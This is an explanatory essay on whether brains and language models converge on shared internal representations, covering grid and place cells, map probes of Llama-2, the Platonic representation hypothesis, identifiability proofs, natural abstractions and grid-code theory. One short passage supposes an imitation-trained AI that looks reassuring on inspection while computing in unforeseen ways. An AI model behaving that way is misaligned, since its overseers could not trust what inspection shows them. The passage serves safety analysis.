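# Convergent representation arguments applied to brains and language models

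## The convergence argument and the maps it concerns

According to a convergence argument, two learners that face the same world or the same task will come to represent information internally in the same way, even if one is a brain and the other a computer program. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use such arguments to explain why different AI models resemble one another and why some resemble brains.

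Maps of space are the most concrete case. Rats have neurons whose firing marks where the animal is, and researchers have recovered the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama-2, a language model that learned only from text. How much we can conclude from this resemblance depends on exactly what is alike. It can easily suggest that brain and model have arrived at the same map because there is only one world to map, and even more easily that the model thinks about places as a person does.

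### Maps in the brain

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats learning a maze acquire a *cognitive map*, an internal model of how places are related that lets them infer things they haven't directly experienced, such as a shortcut. Tolman wrote of a "field map" in the rat's brain, a phrase that Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, calls unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet inside the head. Neuroscientists now use the term more abstractly, for a correspondence between neural activity and the world that allows operations on the activity to yield inferences about the world, such as the shortest path from A to B.

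In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons that fit the idea. They found these *place cells* in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. A place cell fires when the rat is in one or a few particular locations, whichever way the rat is facing. It still fires there when landmarks are removed or the lighting changes.

*Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) then described a stranger kind of neuron in a region that feeds into the hippocampus. A *grid cell* fires whenever the animal stands at any corner of a lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. In the example cell that Redish used in *Through the Grid, a Window on Cognition*, the firing spots are about 50 centimetres apart. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another, and neuroscientists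 call such a group a *grid module*. The lattice persists when landmarks are absent, which led Hafting and colleagues to suspect that it depends on *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that runs two metres north and then one metre east can in principle work out where it is without seeing anything.

Most of the recordings come from rodents in small single enclosures. Jeffery's review describes the map of larger or more complicated spaces as a mosaic of fragments, only some of which preserve distance and direction. When experimenters stretched a box by moving its walls, the firing fields of place cells and grid cells shifted only about half as far as the walls. When they moved a rat to a new environment, many place cells stopped firing or fired somewhere else. Comparisons between "the brain's map" and a language model's map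 of the globe therefore usually rely on maps of small enclosures.

### Maps in a language model

A language model computes a long vector of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each piece of text at each of its layers. Training adjusts the model until it predicts well which piece of text comes next in documents that people wrote. Such a model is an *imitation-trained system*, meaning that training rewards it for reproducing human output and nobody gives it coordinates.

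To look for a map, researchers feed place names to the model, record its hidden states and fit a *probe*, a simple predictor that estimates latitude or longitude from those states. They then test the probe on places left out of the fitting. Good estimates show that the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Researchers also decide in advance what to look for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Xeno-Interpretability* that probes require labels, so they are best at finding distinctions for which people already have a concept.

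In machine learning, *representation* can mean any vector that a system assigns to an input. Philosophers ask for more. Landau and Keren (2026) explain this in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state, and that a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs, which would make the response to the horse a mistake, or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, which would not. One common remedy is to look at what the rest of the system does with the state. A definition that partly addresses the problem is that a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something *and* that the system can use.

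*Representational geometry* is the pattern of distances or similarities among a system's representations of many items. For example, the vectors for Paris and Lyon might lie close together, with the vector for Tokyo far from both. Two systems can share this pattern even if they have quite different numbers of units. In representational similarity analysis, one widely used comparison, two systems are similar when pairs of items fall in the same order of dissimilarity in both (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

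### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the convergence argument runs as follows.

1. The systems learn from one world, or for one task.
2. Success in learning that world or task favours one representation over the alternatives.
3. Brains and artificial models are both subject to the pressures in premise 2.
4. Therefore brains and models come to share representational geometry.

Premise 1 joins two claims with an "or", and it matters which one a given comparison relies on. A rat and an artificial network trained to do path integration share a task, but a rat and a language model share at most a world, since the rat moves about and the model predicts words. That world also reaches them through very different channels. A shared world may still produce some agreement because, according to *Renewing the respect for similarity*, similarity is "out there" for a learner to discover,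 as similar causes tend to have similar consequences. But the channel limits what a learner can pick up. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) count this constraint as an important limitation of their thesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the best-known recent statement of the convergence view.

Premise 2 can fail even when learners have identical data, since a problem may have several equally good solutions. Premise 3 is an empirical question. A brain has to grow, save energy and keep an animal alive, and predicting text requires none of these.

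Language models learn from text written by people who have cognitive maps, so a match between a person's map and a model's map might come from copying. If so, the match would not independently confirm either map. This problem does not arise for a network that learned to navigate without any human data.

Premises 1 to 4 do not establish that a model *reasons* as people do. That conclusion needs an extra premise, that systems with the same geometry also compute with it in the same way. Some proposals for safer AI, such as cognitive emulation, rely on systems that work through problems in humanlike steps, so that people can follow and predict them. If imitating human output produced humanlike maps but an unfamiliar way of using them, the resulting system could look reassuring on inspection and still behave in ways its designers had not foreseen.

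### Four strengths of claim

When researchers report that two systems share a representation, they may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the systems share coarse categories, so that both separate European cities from Asian ones. Shared geometry means that the finer distances also agree, so that Lyon is nearer to Paris than to Naples in both. A shared neural code means that individual units do the same job, as when a unit in an artificial network fires on a triangular lattice, as a grid cell in the brain does. A shared algorithm means that both systems carry out the same steps, such as adding each movement to a running estimate of position.

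Geometry leaves the neural code open, and a line of algebra shows why. Let *x* and *y* be the activity vectors for two places, and let *R* be any rotation of the space they live in. Then

‖*Rx* − *Ry*‖ = ‖*x* − *y*‖,

so every distance survives, although each unit's activity is now a mixture of what several units did before. Apply a rotation that mixes grid cells of different spacings, and the geometry stays exactly as it was while the single units no longer fire on clean lattices. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, accordingly describe the table of dissimilarities that defines a geometry as a summary that "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons".

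Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found a similar separation in a small language model, gemma-2-2b, where two sets of expressions had partly similar arrangements but different directions. One set contained 18 expressions for water in different states, from ice to steam, and the other contained the matching temperatures in degrees Celsius. Within each set, they computed the vectors from colder items to warmer ones, then compared the pattern of similarities among these vectors across the two sets. The rank correlation was 0.62. Shuffled labels gave 0.31 on average, because vectors that share an endpoint resemble each other anyway, so the agreement is real but weaker than the raw figure suggests. Yet corresponding vectors in the two sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction, 0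 a right angle).

Two systems with the same geometry can also use different algorithms. One might calculate distances from coordinates while the other looks them up in a stored table, and both would show the same pattern of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons of primate vision with artificial networks may have produced contradictory findings because researchers mistakenly inferred mechanisms from similarity scores. The four claims are also not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger, since two computers with different processors can run the same algorithm on different codes.

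### Comparing minds by geometry, 1970 to 2024

The idea that representations should be compared by their geometry goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between the relations among representations and the relations among objects a *second-order isomorphism*. In a first-order isomorphism, each representation would resemble its own object. Shepard later suggested, in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (1994), that the principles of minds may reflect the principles of the universe in which they evolved. This evolutionary idea is a forerunner of premises 1 and 2.

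*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgements do not behave like distances because they violate the axioms of a metric. For example, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. If Tversky was right, a geometry fitted to people's judgements leaves out part of how they judge similarity.

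Philosophers took up the matter in a dispute about meaning. Paul Churchland held that a concept is a place in the space of possible neural activity, against the rival view that concepts are wordlike elements in an inner language. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in such spaces. Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied in 1992 by asking when two people have the *same* space. Presumably they do when its dimensions stand for the same properties, but then the theory presupposes the sameness of meaning that it was supposed to explain.

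Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered an answer, which they developed further in a 2000 journal article. They proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing the distances between activity patterns. The method is to present the same *m* stimuli to both networks, compute the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances within each, and correlate the two lists. They tested it by training small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colour categories, giving different networks different numerical encodings of the light. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that received the same encoding but started from different random weights, and still above 0.8 across three of the encodings.

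The second figure is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems. Those three encodings were already correlated with one another, at about 0.6 or higher, before any learning. A fourth encoding, based only on a sample's position in the list, was nearly unrelated to the rest. In a second experiment, networks using it correlated at only about 0.3 with networks that received the light readings, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels. If two networks each put the reds in one cluster and the greens in another, their distances will be correlated almost regardless of how the samples are arranged within each cluster. Much of the agreement could therefore come from these coarse categories.

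Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected on other grounds. The axes of a neural space stand for the activity of neurons, while the axes of a semantic space stand for properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Even if we could match regions across neural spaces perfectly, we would need a separate argument that matching regions have matching content. In their example of the semantic problem, one person thinks of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Nothing in the geometry determines how alike the two people's concepts of Nebraska are. Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity is enough to explain behaviour, since a landscape with a tiger may be very similar to one without.

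Laakso and Cottrell showed that one can compare systems with different numbers of units, and that part of their reply stands. But their method works only if the researcher can label each activity pattern with the stimulus that caused it. The experimental set-up, which lies outside the geometry, ties a point to a particular shade of red. Fodor and Lepore had the stronger argument on that issue.

The method spread regardless, and Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used it with their co-workers to compare monkey and human brain responses to the same images. They traced it back to Shepard and Chipman. Meanwhile, the discovery of grid cells had shown that a single neuron can have a distinctive pattern, a triangular lattice. Anyone who trained an artificial network to navigate could look for the same pattern in its individual units, which would test for a shared code as well as a shared geometry.

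Huh and colleagues turned these scattered comparisons into a general thesis in 2024. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that AI models, as they improve, approach one shared statistical model of reality. They attribute this to the growing range of tasks and size of models. Their evidence is geometric, measuring how closely two models match in which items they place near each other. They are more cautious about brains, suggesting that the resemblance to artificial networks "may be due to" similar tasks and data. Landau and Keren object, much as Fodor and Lepore did to Churchland, that similar geometry does not settle what the geometry is about. The findings so far are compatible with the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

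## Mathematical arguments that learners of one world converge

Mathematics can test premise 2 of the convergence argument, that success favours one representation over the alternatives, by defining a learner and its task, working out the best solutions and checking whether they all have the same geometry. Some learners provably converge, while others can perform perfectly with almost any geometry. Fairly small changes in the assumptions determine which case holds.

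### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues begin with three informal reasons why artificial networks should converge. One is that every added task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can represent photographs in many ways, but fewer of these will work if it must also name objects and judge distances. They count predicting text as many tasks in one. Another reason is that large networks can reach the best representation, if one exists, while small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations.

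Greater size could also make networks less alike, since a large network can express needlessly complicated solutions that a small one cannot. Huh and colleagues therefore include a bias towards simple solutions in their argument. Some of this bias comes from penalties such as *weight decay*, which pushes a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) towards zero during training, and some arises without any penalty.

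Convergence depends more on the simplicity bias than this list suggests. Suppose a network computes its answers by multiplying a hidden layer *h* by a weight matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, we can replace *h* with *Qh* and *W* with *WQ*⁻¹. Every answer stays the same, because *WQ*⁻¹*Qh* = *Wh*. But *Q* can stretch some directions and squeeze others, which changes the distances between representations. This is true however many tasks the network solves, so something besides success at the tasks has to determine the geometry.

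### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues also derive what one simple kind of learner would converge to. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each sense turns events into observations, such as words or patterns of pixels. This mapping is *one-to-one*, meaning that the same event always gives the same observation and different events give different ones. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two moments close together in time contain *a* and *b*, and let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be the overall frequencies of *a* and *b*.

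The learner is *contrastive*, meaning that training rewards it for telling pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn independently at random. It assigns a vector *f*(*a*) to each observation. Its measure of similarity is the inner product ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩, which one gets by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Suppose that a share *q* of the training pairs really occurred close together. By Bayes' rule, the odds that (*a*, *b*) is such a pair are

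*q P*(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *q*) *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)].

The learner does best when its inner product equals the logarithm of these odds. With enough data and a good enough fit, therefore,

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + *c*,

where *c* = log [*q*/(1 − *q*)] is the same for every pair. The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* of *a* and *b*, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If *a* and *b* each have probability 0.1, chance alone would give a joint probability of 0.01. If the actual joint probability is 0.04, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39.

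Now give a second learner a different sense, so that it reads words where the first sees pixels. Because both senses are one-to-one, the word for *a* occurs exactly when the image of *a* does, and all the probabilities are the same. Both learners therefore approach the same table of similarities, apart from the constant. The constant drops out of the distances, since

‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)‖² = ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*a*)⟩ + ⟨*f*(*b*), *f*(*b*)⟩ − 2⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩.

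In this idealised world the two learners end up with the same representational geometry, although neither has seen the other's data.

Vectors with the required similarities do not always exist, because a squared distance cannot be negative. If *a* and *b* in the example each co-occurred with themselves only as often as chance predicts, the right-hand side of the same formula would be 0 + 0 − 2 log 4, which is negative. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if each event co-occurs with itself often enough and no two different events co-occur more often than chance predicts. They call this condition somewhat strict, and *a* and *b* do not meet it because they co-occur more often than chance predicts. Suitable vectors may still exist when the condition is not met, and Huh and colleagues argue that convergence does not require an exact fit.

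### When one sense merges two events

The one-to-one assumption matters more. Suppose that *a* is a leaf, *b* a green patch and *c* a red patch of the same brightness, each with probability 0.1. Leaves occur with green patches as before, with a joint probability of 0.04, and with red patches only by chance, with a joint probability of 0.01. A colour camera distinguishes the patches, but a greyscale camera merges them into one observation. This observation has probability 0.2 and a joint probability with leaves of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, which is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.2) = 2.5 times chance. Bark has probability 0.05 and a joint probability with leaves of 0.015, which is three times chance.

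| Pair | Colour camera | Greyscale camera |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf and green patch | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |
| Leaf and red patch | log 1 = 0 | log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |
| Leaf and bark | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

The leaf is most similar to the green patch for the learner with the colour camera, and to bark for the learner with the greyscale camera. More data will not make them agree, because each learner has already converged perfectly on its own table.

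Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails when one signal carries information that the other cannot. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations will align only up to a limit set by the information the two signals share and the capacity of each model. This is a conjecture, but they did find that language models align better with vision models when image captions are more detailed.

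Their study of colour tests the derivation on real data. They counted how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in 300,000 random samples from a collection of small photographs. They converted each pair's pointwise mutual information into a dissimilarity, then placed the colours in three dimensions so that distances matched the dissimilarities as closely as possible. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and used the distances between the vectors from two text models, one contrastive and the other trained to predict missing words. All three arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people.

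The comparison is visual, and the language results may only reflect copying from people. The photographs are better evidence because a regularity of the physical world was enough to recover much of the human arrangement of colours. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and so have similar colours. But cameras record colour in three channels modelled on human vision, so the photographs were not wholly free of human influence.

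### When equal predictions force equal representations

*Identifiability* theory is about how far two models' representations can differ if their predictions are the same. It applies to a wide class of models, of which contrastive learners are a special case. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a result that covers GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models compute a vector *f*(*x*) for the text so far, *x*, and have a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible next token *y* (a word or part of a word). The probability they assign to *y* is proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)).

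The proof is short. Take two models that always assign the same probabilities, and compare two candidate tokens *y*₁ and *y*₂. When one divides their probabilities, the normalising constants cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) · *f*(*x*) = (*g*′(*y*₁) − *g*′(*y*₂)) · *f*′(*x*),

where the primes mark the second model. If the vectors have *M* dimensions, collect *M* such pairs of tokens and make the differences the columns of matrices *L* and *L*′. Then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) for every text *x*. If both matrices are invertible, *f*′(*x*) = *Af*(*x*) for one fixed invertible matrix *A*. Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the *diversity condition*, and it needs at least *M* + 1 candidate tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with only a thousand or so dimensions, so it passes easily.

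The theorem guarantees that if a linear probe can read latitude from one model's final vectors, some linear probe can read it equally well from the other's. It does not guarantee that the two models share the same geometry, because *A* can stretch as well as rotate, and stretching can change which items are closest together. For example, if three items are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. If the horizontal axis is stretched by a factor of three, the nearest neighbour of the first becomes the third.

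The predictions also have to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that almost equal predictions are not enough if one measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure. It weights each disagreement by the probability of the outcome, so rare tokens barely affect it. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the token adds only about seven millionths to the divergence, but the logarithms in Roeder's proof differ by almost 7.

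Nielsen and colleagues built a counterexample from a model in which the inputs for each label form a cluster near that label's vector. They made a second model by shuffling which clusters lie next to each other, then lengthened the label vectors in both. As the vectors grow, both models give nearly all the probability for each input to the same label, so their predictions become almost identical while the two arrangements remain just as different. In their simulation, the divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation score that would be 1 for linearly equivalent representations never rose above 0.001.

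They found something similar in trained networks. In one image classifier the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in a retrained copy it lay between "automobile" and "horse", although the two had almost the same test loss. This example is weaker than the theorem because the classifiers had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes, and because they reached similar losses without making nearly the same predictions (the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1).

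Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between models' predictions that accounts for rare outcomes. They proved that if two models are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of dimensions, on a scale where 1 is close to unrelated. With a thousand dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005 for the bound to fall below 1. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in both this distance and their representations, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument about size.

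### What removes the remaining freedom

These theorems concern the last layer, where the representation meets the output. Earlier layers can still insert *Q* and undo it later. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the exact extent of this freedom in the simplest case, a network that computes *W*₂*W*₁*x* with no nonlinear step between the two layers. They derived a formula for every choice of weights that minimises the error on the training data, and these solutions allow nearly any hidden geometry. In a task where the network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, they picked a perfect solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden vectors for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in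 the training set.

One might expect an elephant-shaped solution to fail on new data. In the linear network it need not, since solutions with quite different hidden geometries can do equally well on a second dataset. Tolerance of noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the choice of geometry either. What does is tolerance of noise in the weights. If hidden activity is large, small errors in *W*₂ do more damage, and if *W*₂ is large, it amplifies errors in *W*₁. The expected loss therefore grows with

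‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²,

where *X* contains the training inputs. Every solution that minimises this sum has the same geometry, which the training data fix completely. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may come to resemble each other because both benefit from tolerating noisy connections. They present this as a bias that some systems may have, and warn against assuming that systems with the same function have the same representations.

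Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found that training can remove the freedom. They studied linear networks with many layers, placed between fixed matrices representing the rest of a larger system. Two such networks may differ in depth and width, and each may receive the inputs through its own invertible matrix, like two senses observing the same world. The training method is *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Its effect is closely approximated by adding a small penalty on the size of these adjustments.

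The penalty distinguishes between solutions that perform equally well. Stretch one hidden unit's incoming weights by *e*^λ and shrink its outgoing weights by the same factor. The network's output stays the same, but the penalty becomes

*Ae*^(−2λ) + *Be*^(2λ) + other terms,

where *A* and *B* are the parts of the penalty due to the incoming and the outgoing weights. This has a single minimum, at *e*^(4λ) = *A*/*B*, so only one amount of stretching is best. Ziyin and Chuang apply the same reasoning to every direction and conclude that all layers of both networks share one geometry, up to overall scale. Strictly, they prove this for the minimum of the penalised loss and not for the path that training takes to get there.

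None of the three pressures from Huh and colleagues is at work in this proof. There is no variety of tasks, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so they don't differ in capacity or in the simplicity of what they compute. Ziyin and Chuang also list six ways to break the result:

- adding weight decay;
- training in infinitely small steps without random batches, so that the starting weights leave a permanent trace;
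- transforming the targets differently for the two networks;
- stopping at a solution that is not optimal;
- giving each network features that the other never sees;
- a shared solution so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training cannot settle on it.

The first item seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues' claim that weight decay is a source of the simplicity that should make networks converge. Braun and colleagues' formulas explain why both can be partly right. Among networks with the same inputs, the solution with the smallest weights has a unique geometry. But that geometry depends on the form of the inputs, so two learners with different senses will generally arrive at different geometries. The geometry that best tolerates noisy weights stays the same if all the inputs are multiplied by the same invertible matrix. Whether simplicity leads to convergence therefore depends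 on whether training keeps the weights small or keeps the effect of noise in them small.

### Where brains and language models fall outside the proofs

A language model meets the diversity condition but few of the other assumptions. A word may stand for several kinds of event and writers leave most events out, so text is not a one-to-one record of events. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, so order matters, whereas a contrastive learner's similarity between *a* and *b* is the same in both directions. Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers next-token prediction, but only for the final vectors and only when two models assign exactly the same probabilities. Researchers who probe for maps often use earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability there an open problem. Language models are also nonlinear, and developers commonly train them with weight decay,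 so Ziyin and Chuang's proof does not apply.

Brains are even further from meeting these conditions. An animal's movements affect what it observes, so its experience samples the world quite differently from a collection of text. An animal also does not output probabilities over tokens, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a rat and a language model to make equal predictions. Ziyin and Chuang allow their networks to have different inputs but require the same targets, which a rat and a language model do not have. The condition a brain most plausibly satisfies is noise in the weights, because synapses fluctuate. But under that condition the task helps determine the geometry of the representations, so the argument would favour a match only between systems with closely related tasks, such as a rat and a network trained to navigate.

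Some convergence among AI models may have a social cause. Huh and colleagues point out that AI developers often aim for humanlike reasoning and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Models could then become more like each other and more like people, even if other forms of intelligence would work just as well.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. His hypothesis is that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries of it. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a piston requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth argues that the hypothesis, if true, would greatly simplify AI alignment because AI systems would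 reason with roughly the same concepts as people.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which two agents' concepts must be translatable. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as the two halves of a box of gas. A *natural latent* is a variable whose value can be determined from either part alone and which, once known, leaves *X*₁ with no further information about *X*₂. The gas's temperature nearly meets both conditions.

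In the exact case, suppose that two agents agree on the probabilities of what they observe, and that one uses the natural latent *U* and the other *V*. Given *U*, the two halves *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, but one can compute *V* from either half. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so *V* must be constant once *U* is known. Hence *U* determines *V*, and by the same reasoning *V* determines *U*.

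This is a stronger kind of agreement than a similarity score measures, because it matches particular concepts, but it holds only if a natural latent exists. Let *X*₁ be a fair coin and let *X*₂ copy it nine times out of ten. Anything that one can work out with certainty from either coin alone must be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins are correlated, so this pair has no exact natural latent. How much of the world resembles the gas rather than the coins is an empirical question. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, therefore separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the mathematical account of what those abstractions are.

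A reader commenting on Wentworth's post distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Competing scientific schools can each have different useful concepts for the same phenomenon. Alignment becomes much easier only if an AI system has *our* abstractions, and it won't necessarily have them just because they are useful.

### What the learners would converge to

Researchers who accept that models converge have not settled what they converge to. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models come to share a record of which attributes each object has. In their account, an object's vector is a weighted sum of directions for its few attributes, plus noise. The weights vary between models. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, two objects' vectors are similar mainly to the extent that the objects share attributes.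 The same objects will then be close neighbours in all good models, but differences in the weights can still change the larger distances. This would explain why, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correcting for model size removed most of the global agreement between models but not their agreement about neighbours.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues extracted sparse features from many models and found that these often matched across models better than the original vectors did. Their extraction method forces each object to have few active features, so it would produce a sparse description whether or not the models use one. The better match therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the models represent the same attributes.

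*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, raises a more basic objection. The derivation ends at pointwise mutual information, a co-occurrence statistic of the data, not reality itself. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind the statistic. In the greyscale example, the learner's table correctly describes its observations but contains no trace of the difference between red and green. The merged patches also raise Fodor's problem of the badly lit horse. Landau and Keren point out that methods based on covariance cannot solve this problem.

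The objection is mathematically correct, and Huh and colleagues partly anticipate it. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and suggest that the joint distribution of these indices could be the Platonic reality. If so, the two sides disagree about little more than what to call that distribution.

*Reality and Practice* draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that people's shared activities, under physical constraints, link words to images. When those activities change, the co-occurrences change too. Distances between colours in photographs might hardly change, since they depend on surfaces and light. But large models trained on text from different centuries could each converge fully and still group occupations, foods or illnesses differently.

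## Deriving grid codes from the demands of navigation

Navigation should be a favourable case for premise 2 of the convergence argument, because an animal must update its estimate of its position after every step as well as tell places apart. For two decades theorists have tried to show that grid cells are the best way of doing both. If they are, that would explain both the firing of single neurons and the geometry of the population. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review these attempts and argue that, despite some bitter disputes, most of them point to the same few requirements.

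### Four facts to explain

Dorrell and Whittington ask a theory of grid cells to reproduce four facts about rodents:

1. Each grid cell fires on a triangular lattice of locations. Neuroscientists usually call the lattice hexagonal, because every firing spot has six nearest neighbours.
2. Grid cells come in modules whose members have shifted copies of one lattice, and the shifts evenly cover the space between firing spots.
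3. An animal has a handful of modules with different lattices. Early measurements suggested that the spacing grows by a constant factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 from one module to the next, but it is unclear whether the factor really is constant.
4. Some neurons in a neighbouring layer of the cortex fire on a module's lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. These are *conjunctive cells*.

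### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

In a corridor with 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, an animal with one cell for each position needs 60 cells. Path integration is then simple, because if cell 17 is active and the animal steps right, cell 18 should become active next.

The animal could save cells by letting each fire at several scattered positions, so that every place has its own combination of active cells. Twelve cells that are either on or off have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, many more than the animal needs. But one active cell no longer determines which cells should fire next. The animal would have to learn, for each combination, which combination represents the position one step to the right, and nothing it learned at one end of the corridor would help at the other.

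The 12 cells can instead be divided into modules of 3, 4 and 5 cells, with one cell active in each module. The active cell's number is the remainder when the position is divided by the number of cells in the module. At position 17 the active cells are 2, 1 and 2, and at position 18 they are 0, 2 and 3. Wherever the animal is, a step to the right moves the activity in each module to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first. Because 3, 4 and 5 have no common factors, the combination repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps. Twelve cells can therefore distinguish 60 positions and still have a simple rule for each step.

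The number of positions the code can distinguish depends on the sizes of the modules. Modules of 2, 4 and 6 cells also use 12 cells, but their combinations repeat after only 12 steps. The code is also sensitive to small errors. Positions 17 and 57 differ only in the module of 3, so if that module is off by one cell, the animal's estimate can jump 40 places. Real grid cells have broad firing fields, which makes the activity at neighbouring places similar, but places far apart can have similar activity too. The representational geometry of a grid code is therefore quite unlike that of an ordinary map, on which distant places are always far apart.

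Conjunctive cells could carry out the update. In *continuous attractor* models, each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and each conjunctive cell excites the grid cell whose lattice is shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. When the animal heads east, the east-preferring cells are the most active and push the activity eastwards through the module. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from the timing of real neurons' spikes match this shifted arrangement, which is good evidence about the mechanism. But modellers designed these networks to produce grid cells, so the models cannot show that navigation requires them.

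### Efficient coding alone gives place cells

One way to look for such a requirement is to ignore movement and find the most efficient code for position, the one that best distinguishes places with limited neural activity, but this code is usually not a grid.

Suppose a population of neurons should respond similarly to nearby positions and differently to distant ones, and no neuron can have a negative firing rate. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2019) gives the exact solution for positions on a ring and an unlimited number of neurons. The neurons are place cells, each firing in a single stretch of the ring with a response shaped like the top of a cosine wave. These stretches overlap and together cover the ring.

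To get a triangular lattice, theorists have to change the problem so that it favours a particular *spatial frequency*, the number of times a pattern repeats per metre. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, did this with one artificial neuron that received input from 625 simulated place cells as a virtual animal wandered around a box. The learning rule adjusted the neuron's connections to make its output vary as much as possible, while holding the total squared strength of the connections fixed. The neuron came to fire on a square lattice when connections could be negative and on a triangular lattice when they could not. Over about 1,500 simulations, the average score for sixfold symmetry was 0.30 when negative connections were allowed and 1.07 when they were not.

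### Why the lattice is triangular

Any pattern of connection strengths across the box is a sum of waves. In Dordek and colleagues' model, the variance of the neuron's output is

Σ |*Ĵ*(*k*)|² |*r̂*(*k*)|²,

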